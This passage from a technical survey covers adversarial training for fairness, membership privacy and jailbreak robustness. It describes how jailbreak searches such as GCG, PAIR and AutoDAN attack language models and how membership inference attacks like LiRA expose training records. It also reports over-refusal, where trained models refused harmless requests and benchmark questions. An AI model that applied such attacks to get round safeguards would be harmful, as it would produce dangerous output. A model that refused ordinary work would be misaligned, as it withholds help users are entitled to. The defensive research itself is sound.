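The last row is not a fair test on names, because that version of SenSR was trained against the same names. On food, it did much worse than the version that used 11,000 baby names from New York City. Yurochkin and colleagues call this fairness over-fitting and warn that a list of protected words can be too specific.

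The experiment on the Adult income data used three protected directions: recorded sex, recorded race, and the weights of a logistic regression that predicts sex from everything else. Spouse consistency is the share of people whose prediction stays the same when "husband" becomes "wife" or the reverse. The other consistency measure changes sex and race instead. The gaps are typical differences in true positive rates across both high and low earners.

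| Method | Balanced accuracy | Spouse consistency | Sex and race consistency | Gap by sex | Gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.9% | 84.8% | 86.5% | 0.179 | 0.089 |
| Directions deleted | 82.7% | 86.8% | 100% | 0.145 | 0.064 |
| Second network that guesses the attribute | 81.5% | 80.7% | 84.1% | 0.082 | 0.070 |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 0.068 | 0.055 |

Using the second network from Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's method narrowed the gaps between groups but made the model less consistent than ordinary training did. So a model can become fairer to groups while treating more individuals differently because of their sex or race.

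SenSR's advantage over simple deletion is harder to explain. Deletion already makes the network completely insensitive to the three directions, so SenSR's extra spouse consistency must come from something else. The small, penalized moves in other directions may be responsible. Some of the gain may also come from distinguishing less between people in general, since a model that gave everyone the same prediction would be perfectly consistent. That would fit with SenSR's loss of four points of balanced accuracy.

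### SenSeI penalises different answers

SenSR's adversary looks for a higher loss, so the method measures fairness through accuracy. In SenSeI, the adversary looks for a different answer, whether or not it is wrong:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}[L(\theta,x,y)]+\rho\,\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert^2\big]$$

The network's raw scores are h(x), and the average fair distance between x and x′ must stay within ε. The actual penalty is also divided by the number of classes. The developer uses ρ to set the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. SenSeI differs from SenSR much as TRADES differs from PGD training.

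Suppose changing a good borrower's protected features lowers the predicted probability of repayment from 99% to 90%. The loss rises only from 0.01 to 0.11, so SenSR has little to correct, but the log-odds fall by 2.4, which SenSeI penalises.

Yurochkin and Sun compared both methods with counterfactual logit pairing, which also penalises differences between outputs but swaps in a random word from a list instead of searching for the worst change. One task was to detect toxic comments. It had 50 interchangeable identity words, such as "gay" and "straight", and training used 25 of them. The other task was to predict occupations from biographies, with male and female pronouns swapped. Consistency is the share of texts that get the same prediction in every version.

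| Method | Comments, balanced accuracy | Comments, consistency | Biographies, balanced accuracy | Biographies, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.7% | 62.1% | 84.2% | 94.2% |
| Random swaps | 79.5% | 76.3% | 84.1% | 97.4% |
| SenSR | 79.4% | 72.9% | 84.2% | 97.6% |
| SenSeI | 79.1% | 77.3% | 84.3% | 97.7% |

SenSeI has the highest consistency in both tasks, but on comments it beats random swaps by only one point, and the stated uncertainty is over four points. Searching for the worst case therefore added little when a good word list was available. It is more useful for data such as income records, which have no obvious list of swaps. On those records, SenSeI cut the gap by sex to 0.043 and raised spouse consistency to 94.5%, but balanced accuracy fell to 76.8%.

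### Who chooses the distance?

In the last row of the lending table, the developer protects the wrong feature, repayment history. When the adversary can change repayment history freely, training selects the model that relies on neighbourhood. If the developer instead lets the adversary change recorded race freely but overlooks neighbourhood, moving the applicant to another neighbourhood uses up the adversary's budget, so the model that uses neighbourhood as a proxy for race can pass the audit.

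SenSR's income experiment used only one regression, which can easily miss proxies for protected features. INLP, a linear erasure method, repeats its step for this reason.

Yurochkin and colleagues proved that the result of a fairness audit on a sample holds approximately for the population, but their bound includes a term for error in the distance used to measure how similar people are. More data shrinks the other terms, but this one shrinks only if the estimate of the distance improves, so errors in the distance limit how reliable a fairness certificate can be.

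Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the distance or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. Lenders and colleges already use rough versions, such as credit scores and test results, but these rely on disputed judgements. For example, one argument for affirmative action is that test scores understate the potential of people who had fewer opportunities. If so, a distance based on those scores needs correcting.

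Few institutions have published such a distance. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) calls this a major obstacle to adoption and proposes learning from human feedback on a model's decisions without first specifying a distance. Other papers estimate the distance from data. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) introduced FACE, the method that extracts directions from groups of comparable examples. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) used people's ratings of how likely defendants were to reoffend, because these are easier to obtain than judgements of how similar two defendants are. A distance learned from such ratings may reproduce the raters' prejudices.

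Changing only the sex entry in a record raises another problem, because sex may have influenced other entries, such as occupation. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) builds such influences into the robust training problem and gives error bounds for when the causal structure is estimated.

### Paired prompts for language models

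Researchers now run the résumé test on language models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audits 14 models, using over 24,000 pairs of applications for each. OpenAI's 2023 model favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points, a 2024 model favoured Black-sounding names by 0.61 points, and a 2026 model showed no gap.

A simple audit may miss bias that appears in practice. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that interview rates differed by up to 12% after it added details such as a company's name and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Neutralising the race and gender directions in the models' activations brought the differences below 2.5% in every case. Like the deletion tests above, this method removes protected directions without training against an adversary.

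Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, applied the idea to training. They wrote 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is Black or white, or female or male. They started with a small language model fine-tuned on prompts that never mention people, then applied reinforcement learning. In this step, a reward model scores several answers to each prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The answers became more helpful, but differences between groups grew.

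The reward model was part of the cause. It scored identical answers about 0.24 higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. That alone has no effect on training, which compares answers only within a prompt. But the reward model also scored answers higher under the prompt that had produced them, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. This rewarded the language model for tailoring its answers to race and gender.

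The best remedy swaps the gendered words in the answers for a woman and for a man so that both concern the same person, scores them under the same prompt, and penalises any difference in average score. It retained most of the gain in helpfulness and did best on open-ended answers, as graded by three other language models whose agreement was only fair. Bias still grew, but more slowly. The method also reduces the adversary to a single swap chosen in advance, so training does not search for other cues, such as names or dialect.

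Matching the model's next-word probabilities across the two prompts worked well on multiple-choice tests but not on longer answers. When asked how to reach a savings goal, a model trained this way told a white user that race was irrelevant but directed a Black user to Black-led institutions.

Whether that advice is unfair again depends on the distance, which Demir and colleagues replaced with labels. They labelled 1,737 prompt pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, as needing the same answer, and 379, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers, as needing different ones. They accepted either for the other 466, including requests for advice before a blind date. They acknowledge that these labels are contestable, and plan to release the prompt pairs without the grading rubrics to avoid presenting their judgements as ground truth.

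## Hiding who was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, an attacker uses a model's behaviour to guess whether a particular person's record was in its training data. This can reveal sensitive information. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone in the training data has had that disease. One defence trains the model against a second network that makes these guesses, much as fairness researchers trained models against a network that guesses an applicant's sex.

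### How overfitting exposes records

Training adjusts a network only to lower its loss on the training records. A large network can memorise these records, and it then tends to be more confident about them than about similar records that were not in the training data. The invented numbers below are the probabilities that two models assign to the correct diagnosis.

| Patient | In the training data? | Overfitted model | Less overfitted model |
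|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 99% | 88% |
| B | Yes | 98% | 60% |
| C | No | 91% | 90% |
| D | No | 40% | 62% |

With the overfitted model, an attacker who guesses "member" whenever the probability is above 95% is right about all four patients. With the other model, the attacker can't get more than two right at any threshold, which is no better than chance. The attacker needs each patient's record and diagnosis, but not the model's weights.

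### Training against the attacker

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, trained a classifier f against an attack network h:

$$\min_f\Big[L_D(f)+\lambda\max_h\Big(\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_D[\ln h]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_R[\ln(1-h)]\Big)\Big]$$

D is the training set and R is a reference set of similar records that the classifier does not learn to label. The attack network sees a record, its correct label and the classifier's prediction, and h is its estimate of the probability that the record is in D. The program alternates between two steps:

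1. Update the attack network one or more times, using equal numbers of records from D and R, so that it gets better at telling them apart.
2. Update the classifier once on new records from D, to lower its classification loss plus λ ln h.

The second step makes the classifier's predictions on training records look more like its predictions on unseen ones. If the two sets of predictions become identical, even the best attacker can only give each record a 0.5 probability of having been in the training data. Nasr and his co-authors described this as a guarantee of privacy, but it requires training against the best possible attacker, as do the fairness proofs for a second network.

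They tested the method on shopping records, hospital records and CIFAR-100. The last column follows from their training and test accuracies.

| Data | Test accuracy, ordinary | Test accuracy, defended | Attack accuracy, ordinary | Attack accuracy, defended | Guessing from errors alone, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 80.1% | 76.5% | 67.6% | 51.6% | 57.9% |
| Hospital | 51.9% | 47.5% | 63.0% | 51.0% | 53.8% |
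| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 44.7% | 43.6% | 53.2% | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 70.6% | 67.6% | 54.5% | 51.0% | 56.4% |

The defence seems to reduce the attacker's accuracy to near chance while lowering test accuracy by a few points. It also needs a lot of data outside the training set. On the shopping records, attack accuracy was 59.2% with 1,000 reference records and 51.6% with 20,000, the size of the training set.

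However, a much simpler attack beats the attack network in all four cases. It guesses "member" whenever the classifier is right about a record and "non-member" otherwise. The defended shopping classifier was right about 92.2% of its training records and 76.5% of test records, so this attack is correct for 92.2% of members and 23.5% of non-members, an average of 57.9%.

The scoring may explain part of the discrepancy. Nasr and colleagues averaged the probability that the attack network assigned to the right answer. A network that assigned a membership probability of 0.52 to every member and 0.48 to every non-member would score only 52%, although a threshold of 0.5 would classify everyone correctly.

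### Early stopping does as well

Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, re-tested the defence with attacks that need no second network. One attack guessed from the classifier's errors. Others compared its confidence with a threshold for each class, set using a shadow model, which an attacker trains on similar data to imitate the target. They also compared the defence with early stopping. They saved the undefended classifier after each pass through the data and picked a version with test accuracy similar to the defended classifier's.

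| Training | Shopping, test accuracy | Shopping, best attack | Hospital, test accuracy | Hospital, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.9% | 67.6% | 52.3% | 67.8% |
| Against an attack network | 76.6% | 59.5% | 46.4% | 58.6% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 76.4% | 59.2% | 47.9% | 59.5% |

Adversarial training did reduce the leak, but stopping early reduced it about as much and needs neither a second network nor a reference set.

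Song and Mittal also tested MemGuard, which adds noise to a trained classifier's output probabilities so that an attack network gives an example a 0.5 probability of having been in the training data. MemGuard never changes the predicted label, so an attacker can still guess membership from whether the prediction is correct, as accurately as before. The MemGuard paper reported attack accuracies of about 50% on two datasets, but Song and Mittal reached 69.1% and 74.2%.

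### The few people an average hides

All these figures are averages over many records. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) shows why such averages are misleading by comparing two imaginary attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random for the rest. The other is right 50.05% of the time for everyone. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first seriously harms anyone's privacy.

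A membership attack can also be accurate overall without reliably identifying members. One attack on a CIFAR-10 network guessed that a picture was in the training data if the network's loss on it was low. It was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of pictures with the lowest losses, where it was most confident. Its overall accuracy came from recognising non-members, which have high losses.

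Carlini and his co-authors therefore proposed measuring the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate. This is the share of members that an attack correctly identifies when it mistakes only, say, 0.1% of non-members for members. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) calls this the usual measure.

The LiRA attack accounts for some records being easier to classify than others. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record and half without. The attacker converts each model's confidence p in the record's correct label to ln(p/(1 − p)), fits one bell curve to each half, and then checks which curve better fits the target model's converted confidence.

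Suppose the target is 95% confident about each of two pictures, which gives a score of 2.94, and that all the curves have a standard deviation of 1. For a typical ship, shadow models trained with the picture average 3.2, and those trained without it average 3.0. The two curves are almost equally high at 2.94, so the attacker learns almost nothing. For a ship on dry land, the averages are 3 and −1, so a score of 2.94 is about 2,400 times as likely if the picture was in the training data.

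On CIFAR-10, LiRA identified 8.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The simple loss attack identified none, and the best earlier attack, which had an average accuracy of only 53.5%, identified 2.2%.

The 8.4% figure is an average over members, and some members can be much easier to identify. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) used 20,000 trained models to measure the risk for each CIFAR-10 picture separately. At the same false positive rate, LiRA identified about 4% of members overall but identified the most exposed picture 99.9% of the time. The most exposed pictures were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, and a person with a rare disease could be similarly exposed.

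### A bound on every attacker

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) gives the standard definition. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results, a training method M must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

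Let S be the set of trained models for which an attacker would answer "member". The left side is then the attacker's true positive rate for that record, and the probability on the right is the false positive rate. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible δ, the true positive rate is at most 0.27% if ε = 1 and 5.5% if ε = 4. If ε = 8, the bound exceeds 100%, so it doesn't limit the true positive rate.

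The bound covers every attacker, including ones nobody has invented, and every record, however unusual. Training against one attack network gives no such assurance.

The usual method, DP-SGD, computes a separate gradient for each record, shortens any that exceed a set length, and adds random noise to each update. The shortening and the noise both make learning harder. According to Aerni and colleagues, exceeding 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without public data required so little noise that ε could be over 100 million, which is too high to give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

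DP-SGD can still be useful without a meaningful privacy guarantee. Aerni and colleagues tuned it for high accuracy and compared it with five other defences, all at 88% accuracy or more. DP-SGD protected privacy best against attacks adapted to each defence and aimed at the most vulnerable records. Aerni and colleagues left out Nasr and colleagues' method because other researchers had already circumvented it, though *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) still lists that method among the available defences.

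Recent attacks also do badly against DP-SGD. In *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026), four attacks, including LiRA, came close to random guessing when ε was about 6 to 9. *DIME* (2026) reports the same for five attacks on image generators trained on 1,000 photographs of faces, with ε at 1, 4 and 10. The *DIME* result is an average accuracy, so it could miss a few people whose membership is exposed. The privacy bound still limits that exposure at ε = 1 but gives almost no protection at ε = 10.

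### Ordinary precautions

Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, tested whether ordinary measures against overfitting also weaken LiRA. They altered the training images in more ways, randomly switched off some of the network's units during training, and penalised large weights more heavily. They also tested starting from a network already trained on ImageNet.

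| Training on CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy | Test loss divided by training loss | Members identified at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.3% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| The same, starting from an ImageNet network | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% |

Privacy improved here without loss of accuracy, although on CIFAR-100 the stronger measures alone lowered accuracy by about a point. The ratio of losses is a useful warning sign. The standard network's accuracy was only 6 points lower on test pictures than on training pictures, which doesn't show how much more confident it was about the training pictures.

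An attacker's positive guesses are also less reliable when few candidates are members, because there are more chances for false alarms and fewer for correct guesses. With the stronger measures and a very strict threshold set from shadow models, 91% of LiRA's positive guesses were right on average when 10% of the candidates were members, compared with 67% when 1% were.

These are also averages over the dataset, so they do not show that the most unusual records are safe. If training starts from a network already trained on ImageNet, the protection covers only the pictures added later, not those in ImageNet.

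### Robust training can expose members

Adversarial training against altered pictures can make it easier to infer whether a picture was in the training data. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tried to infer this from three kinds of CIFAR-10 network, using the network's confidence on either the original picture or the picture after a PGD attack.

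| Training | Inference from original picture | Inference from attacked picture |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.4% | 50.9% |
| PGD | 74.9% | 75.7% |
| TRADES | 61.2% | 67.1% |

Adversarial training leaks who was in the training data because the network resists attacks better on training pictures than on test pictures, the same gap seen in robust overfitting. The PGD-trained network correctly classified 96.1% of attacked training pictures but only 46.6% of attacked test pictures. Given an equal mix of the two, someone who guesses that a picture was in the training data whenever the network classifies its attacked version correctly would therefore be right 74.7% of the time. Early stopping and extra training pictures reduce robust overfitting, so they should also reduce this leak.

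Robustness can conflict with another kind of privacy. Model inversion attacks try to reconstruct training inputs, such as faces, from a trained model. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) finds that recent defences against these attacks work by making models rely on features that small perturbations can change. It offers a training method that lets developers trade robustness against this kind of privacy.

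### Demographic parity can hide an attribute

Some fairness methods improve privacy. In *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022) studied attackers who try to infer a person's sex or race from a model's output. If the attacker sees only yes-or-no decisions, the best possible accuracy, averaged over the two groups, is

$$\tfrac12\,(1+\text{gap in approval rates})$$

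For the bank in the earlier lending example, whose gap is 0.18, this gives the same 59% as before. Enforcing demographic parity reduces it to 50%, but enforcing equalised odds leaves it at 59% because the bank already satisfies that criterion.

On census data, attackers who saw only the model's decisions inferred race with 56% accuracy and sex with 58%. Those who saw its probabilities reached 61% and 68%. Aalmoes and colleagues then retrained the models for demographic parity, using Agarwal and colleagues' constraint method for decisions and a second network for probabilities. Both methods brought the attacks' accuracy close to 50%. The constraint method reduced the model's own accuracy by 15% on the census data and 5% on medical records.

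This protection covers only the model's outputs. A newly trained classifier may still recover the attribute from the model's internal features, as Elazar and Goldberg showed. Fairness training can also make membership inference easier. Aalmoes and his co-authors cite work by Chang and Shokri, who found that this training increases overfitting and that the added risk falls mainly on minority groups.

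## Language models trained to behave safely under attack

Developers train language models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as making a bomb. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a harmful answer anyway. In adversarial training against jailbreaks, the adversary looks for a change that makes the model comply with a harmful request, and the learner adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite the change. The learner must also keep the model from refusing harmless requests, which is called over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything would pass any test that consists only of attacks.

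### Why text makes the adversary's problem hard

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can brighten a pixel by one level but can only swap a token for another, so PGD's small steps don't work. An attacker also can't try every possible change, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt.

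Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used automated search for attacks, uses gradients to shortlist token changes, then runs the model on hundreds of them to find the best one. Adversarial training needs thousands of attacks, but *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on language models and defences against them, reports that GCG takes 20 minutes to produce one against a model with 7 billion weights.

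The adversary's goal is also harder to define. An image has one correct label, so the attacker succeeds by causing any other answer, whereas a harmful request has countless harmful answers and no formula separates them from harmless ones. During training, most methods avoid this problem by choosing one harmful reply in advance and letting the adversary make that reply more likely. In testing, the model answers freely and a judge, usually another language model, decides whether the answer is harmful. The judge in *HarmBench* counts an answer as harmful if the model clearly tried to help, even if the code it wrote would not run, so that a model isn't rated safe just because it is incompetent.

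Different judges can report very different success rates for the same attack. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) attacked Meta's Llama 3 8B with PAIR, in which a second language model keeps revising the request. The success rate was 8.9% according to one judge and 54.0% according to the *HarmBench* judge. When the researchers read the answers themselves, it appeared that in some cases most of the successes reported by the *HarmBench* judge were false alarms. Attack success rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies used the same judge.

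### Searching over prompts

Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), the training method in *HarmBench*, attacks real text and saves time by reusing its attacks. It borrows this idea from "free" adversarial training on images. The program keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts, each paired with a harmful reply, and repeats three steps:

1. Draw eight prompts from the pool and improve each with five steps of GCG against the current weights.
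2. Compute −ln(1 − p) for the harmful reply and −ln q for a fixed refusal, where p and q are the probabilities the model gives them.
3. Add the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, and adjust the weights to lower the total.

If the model gives the harmful reply a probability of 0.6 and the refusal 0.3, the two losses in the second step are 0.92 and 1.20. Every 50 updates, the program resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. Searching from scratch for eight attacks in each of the 500 updates would take over 1,300 hours on one graphics processor, whereas R2D2's whole training run took 128 processor-hours (16 hours on eight processors).

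GCG attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models at the time. R2D2 improved robustness to every attack in the benchmark, but the improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR. The model scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, while a comparable model without R2D2 scored 6.5. *HarmBench* concluded that adversarial training could greatly improve robustness while preserving general performance.

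That conclusion overlooked how often the R2D2 model refused harmless requests. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) gave it 40 such requests, including "Tell me a story", and it answered only 42.5% of them. The harmful requests used in training were mostly commands, and the model had partly learned to refuse commands in general, even harmless ones.

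This did not show up on standard knowledge tests because testers usually run them without the chat template, the fixed text that marks the turns of a conversation. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the R2D2 model scored 61.7%, slightly more than an ordinary model built on the same base. With the chat template, it refused 308 of the 5,700 questions.

### Perturbing the embeddings

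A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Xhonneux and colleagues let the adversary add a small change, limited in Euclidean length, to the embedding of every token in the prompt. Because embeddings vary continuously, the adversary can again use gradient steps. The altered embeddings generally match no real token, so no user could type them. The method is therefore useful only if resistance to these changes carries over to real prompts.

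It needs much less computation than R2D2. Ten attack steps take 20 forward and backward passes through the network, compared with 2,570 for each attack update in R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues estimated that R2D2's full training needs at least 299 times as many passes. They assumed 2,000 updates for R2D2, whereas *HarmBench* describes 500. The ratio may therefore be smaller, but the difference is still large.

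They tried two objectives. CAT uses a loss similar to R2D2's, including the harmless conversations. CAPO needs no harmless conversations, because it measures how far the model has moved from the original one. Let p be the current model's probabilities under attack and p₀ the original model's probabilities without it:

$$h=\ln\frac{p(\text{refusal})}{p_0(\text{refusal})}-\ln\frac{p(\text{harmful})}{p_0(\text{harmful})},\qquad \text{loss}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

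With β = 0.25, the loss is zero at h = 2, so the attacked model should favour the refusal over the harmful reply about 7.4 times as strongly as the original model did. A larger h raises the loss again, which discourages the model from learning to refuse everything.

The table shows the share of 40 harmless requests that each model answered and how often three attacks succeeded on 40 harmful requests. AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts by repeatedly varying and selecting them.

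| Base model | Training | Harmless requests answered | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | Ordinary | 100% | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 7.28 |
| Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 5.74 |
| Zephyr 7B | Embedding attacks | 99% | 5% | 0% | 10% | 5.51 |
| Mistral 7B | Ordinary | 100% | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 6.74 |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 100% | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 5.81 |
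| Phi-3-mini | Ordinary | 97.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 8.14 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 65% | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 7.39 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7.53 |

Robustness to embedding changes carried over to GCG and AutoDAN, but not reliably to PAIR. (For PAIR against R2D2, the paper's text gives 40% instead of 60%.) Every trained model lost some conversational quality, and CAT made Phi-3-mini refuse about a third of the harmless requests. Each test used only 40 requests, so the true success rate could be several percent even where the measured rate is 0%.

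The attacks were necessary, since training with the CAPO loss but no attacks left the success rate of GCG almost unchanged. Xhonneux and colleagues also checked for gradient masking by removing the limit on the changes. The attack then broke every model, as it should if gradients are not masked. They report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but the p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only four models.

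A version with a single attack step gave similar protection against GCG on one small model, but it wasn't tested against other attacks. Such tests matter because image models trained with one-step attacks have often remained vulnerable to multi-step attacks.

*MixAT* (2025) combines the two approaches by adding some attacks on real text to embedding attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT's running time as comparable to that of CAT and CAPO. The same paper cites evidence that training against added text of one length can protect against much longer additions, with the protected length growing as the square of the training length.

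### Perturbing hidden activations

The adversary can also act later in the computation. A language model processes embeddings through a series of layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Latent adversarial training perturbs these activations. Let f be the layers before the perturbation and g the layers after it:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

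In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) wanted to protect models against failures that nobody had found an input for. Their training adversary edits the model's activations, although they were not worried about a real attacker doing so. Deeper layers represent more abstract concepts, so a small change there may trigger a harmful behaviour that would otherwise take a very unusual prompt. Some of the edited activations could never arise from a real input, so the adversary tests more than necessary, but this is also why it may reach failures that a search over prompts would miss.

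They first tested latent training on an ImageNet classifier, using 18 kinds of attack not used in training. They trained many versions with different settings and measured how well each method combined clean accuracy with robustness. On this measure, latent training improved the classifier 68% more than ordinary adversarial training. Many of the ordinary runs made the classifier less robust to the new attacks.

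Casper and colleagues' adversary simply tries to make the correct answer less likely. Sheshadri and colleagues gave it a specific harmful reply to aim for, as in R2D2. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, give the objective as

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2<6.0}\;L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big)-L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

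where y is a refusal and ỹ a harmful reply. The adversary raises the total by making the refusal less likely and the harmful reply more likely, and the learner does the opposite. In their setting, the adversary takes 16 steps of PGD and perturbs the embeddings and the activations at layers 8, 16 and 24. The learner then makes four weight updates before the next attack.

The second term has no lower limit, because a model can always make the harmful reply less likely. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a similar term tended to dominate training and produce models that refused harmless requests, so they almost switched it off once it passed a threshold. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used −ln(1 − p) for the harmful reply, which levels off at zero as p falls. They also penalised changes in the model's answers to harmless requests.

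They trained Llama 3 8B with perturbations at the embeddings and in four hidden layers:

| Training | MMLU | Harmless requests answered | PAIR | GCG | Average of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.8% | 100% | 8.9% | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| Refusal training, no adversary | 63.9% | 100% | 14.3% | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| With embedding and latent attacks | 61.3% | 99.8% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

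Refusal training without an adversary stopped most attacks, though PAIR became more successful. Adding the adversary cut the average success rate by another two thirds, but it took nine times the computation and lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. The comparison does not separate the effects of the latent and embedding attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested an untargeted adversary, which only makes refusals less likely. Training with it protected the model about as well as training with their targeted adversary against some attacks, but much less well against GCG.

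Assogba and colleagues compared latent training with a method that shifts selected features of the model's activations while it answers, without changing its weights. A developer can adjust the strength of the shift at any time. On Llama 3.1 8B, this method was about as safe as latent training and preserved much more of the model's usefulness. On the other three models, latent training was safer, but its balance between safety and usefulness was fixed.

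### A wider range of simulated failures

Several newer methods choose adversarial perturbations differently. Refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT), from 2025, relies on the finding that a single direction in the activations largely controls whether a model refuses. It subtracts the average activation for harmful prompts from the average for harmless prompts and moves activations in the resulting direction. This takes one forward pass and no search. The related method Deep-Refusal removes the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens. Distribution-aware training (DAT), from 2026, uses a diffusion-based language model to generate a wider variety of adversarial prompts.

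*Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that all these methods simulate too narrow a range of failures. An adversary that aims for a fixed harmful reply makes the model fail in much the same way each time, and removing the refusal direction mostly produces direct compliance. Real jailbreaks also lead models to give harmful answers through role-play, computer code or other languages.

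Their adversary learns 64 directions at once, without a target reply. It adds each direction to the activations at layer 10 and measures the average change this causes at layer 20 over a batch of harmful prompts. These 64 averages form the columns of a matrix, and the adversary maximises the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. This favours changes that are large, consistent across prompts and different from one another. For example, two changes of length 1 give a nuclear norm of 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles. The learner then trains the model to refuse harmful requests whichever direction is added, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

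Chen and colleagues tested the methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. The table gives harmfulness as a judge's score from 0 to 100, first averaged over seven attacks and then for one that hides requests in code. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but borderline requests that the model refused. The win rate compares the trained model's general answers with the original model's, and the last column is the average score on tests of science, mathematics and truthfulness.

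| Base model | Training | Harmfulness, seven attacks | Harmfulness, code attack | Over-refusal | Win rate | Academic tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Original | 29.4 | 23.3 | 5.6% | 50.0% | 79.4% |
| Qwen | Targeted latent | 10.2 | 19.9 | 21.5% | 47.5% | 75.1% |
| Qwen | ReFAT | 8.9 | 18.9 | 16.7% | 46.9% | 74.0% |
| Qwen | Deep-Refusal | 9.0 | 20.2 | 18.1% | 48.2% | 75.3% |
| Qwen | DAT | 8.7 | 19.4 | 15.4% | 47.3% | 75.8% |
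| Qwen | Target-free | 4.1 | 6.3 | 12.5% | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama | Original | 15.7 | 22.3 | 10.0% | 50.0% | 63.9% |
| Llama | Targeted latent | 6.6 | 19.2 | 38.4% | 46.3% | 61.9% |
| Llama | ReFAT | 7.2 | 18.7 | 29.9% | 47.7% | 61.5% |
| Llama | Deep-Refusal | 6.7 | 19.1 | 32.3% | 48.6% | 62.3% |
| Llama | DAT | 6.3 | 19.0 | 27.4% | 47.8% | 63.0% |
| Llama | Target-free | 4.2 | 8.3 | 19.5% | 47.6% | 63.1% |
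| Mistral | Original | 50.8 | 25.9 | 1.2% | 50.0% | 58.1% |
| Mistral | Targeted latent | 12.7 | 22.8 | 4.7% | 47.0% | 56.8% |
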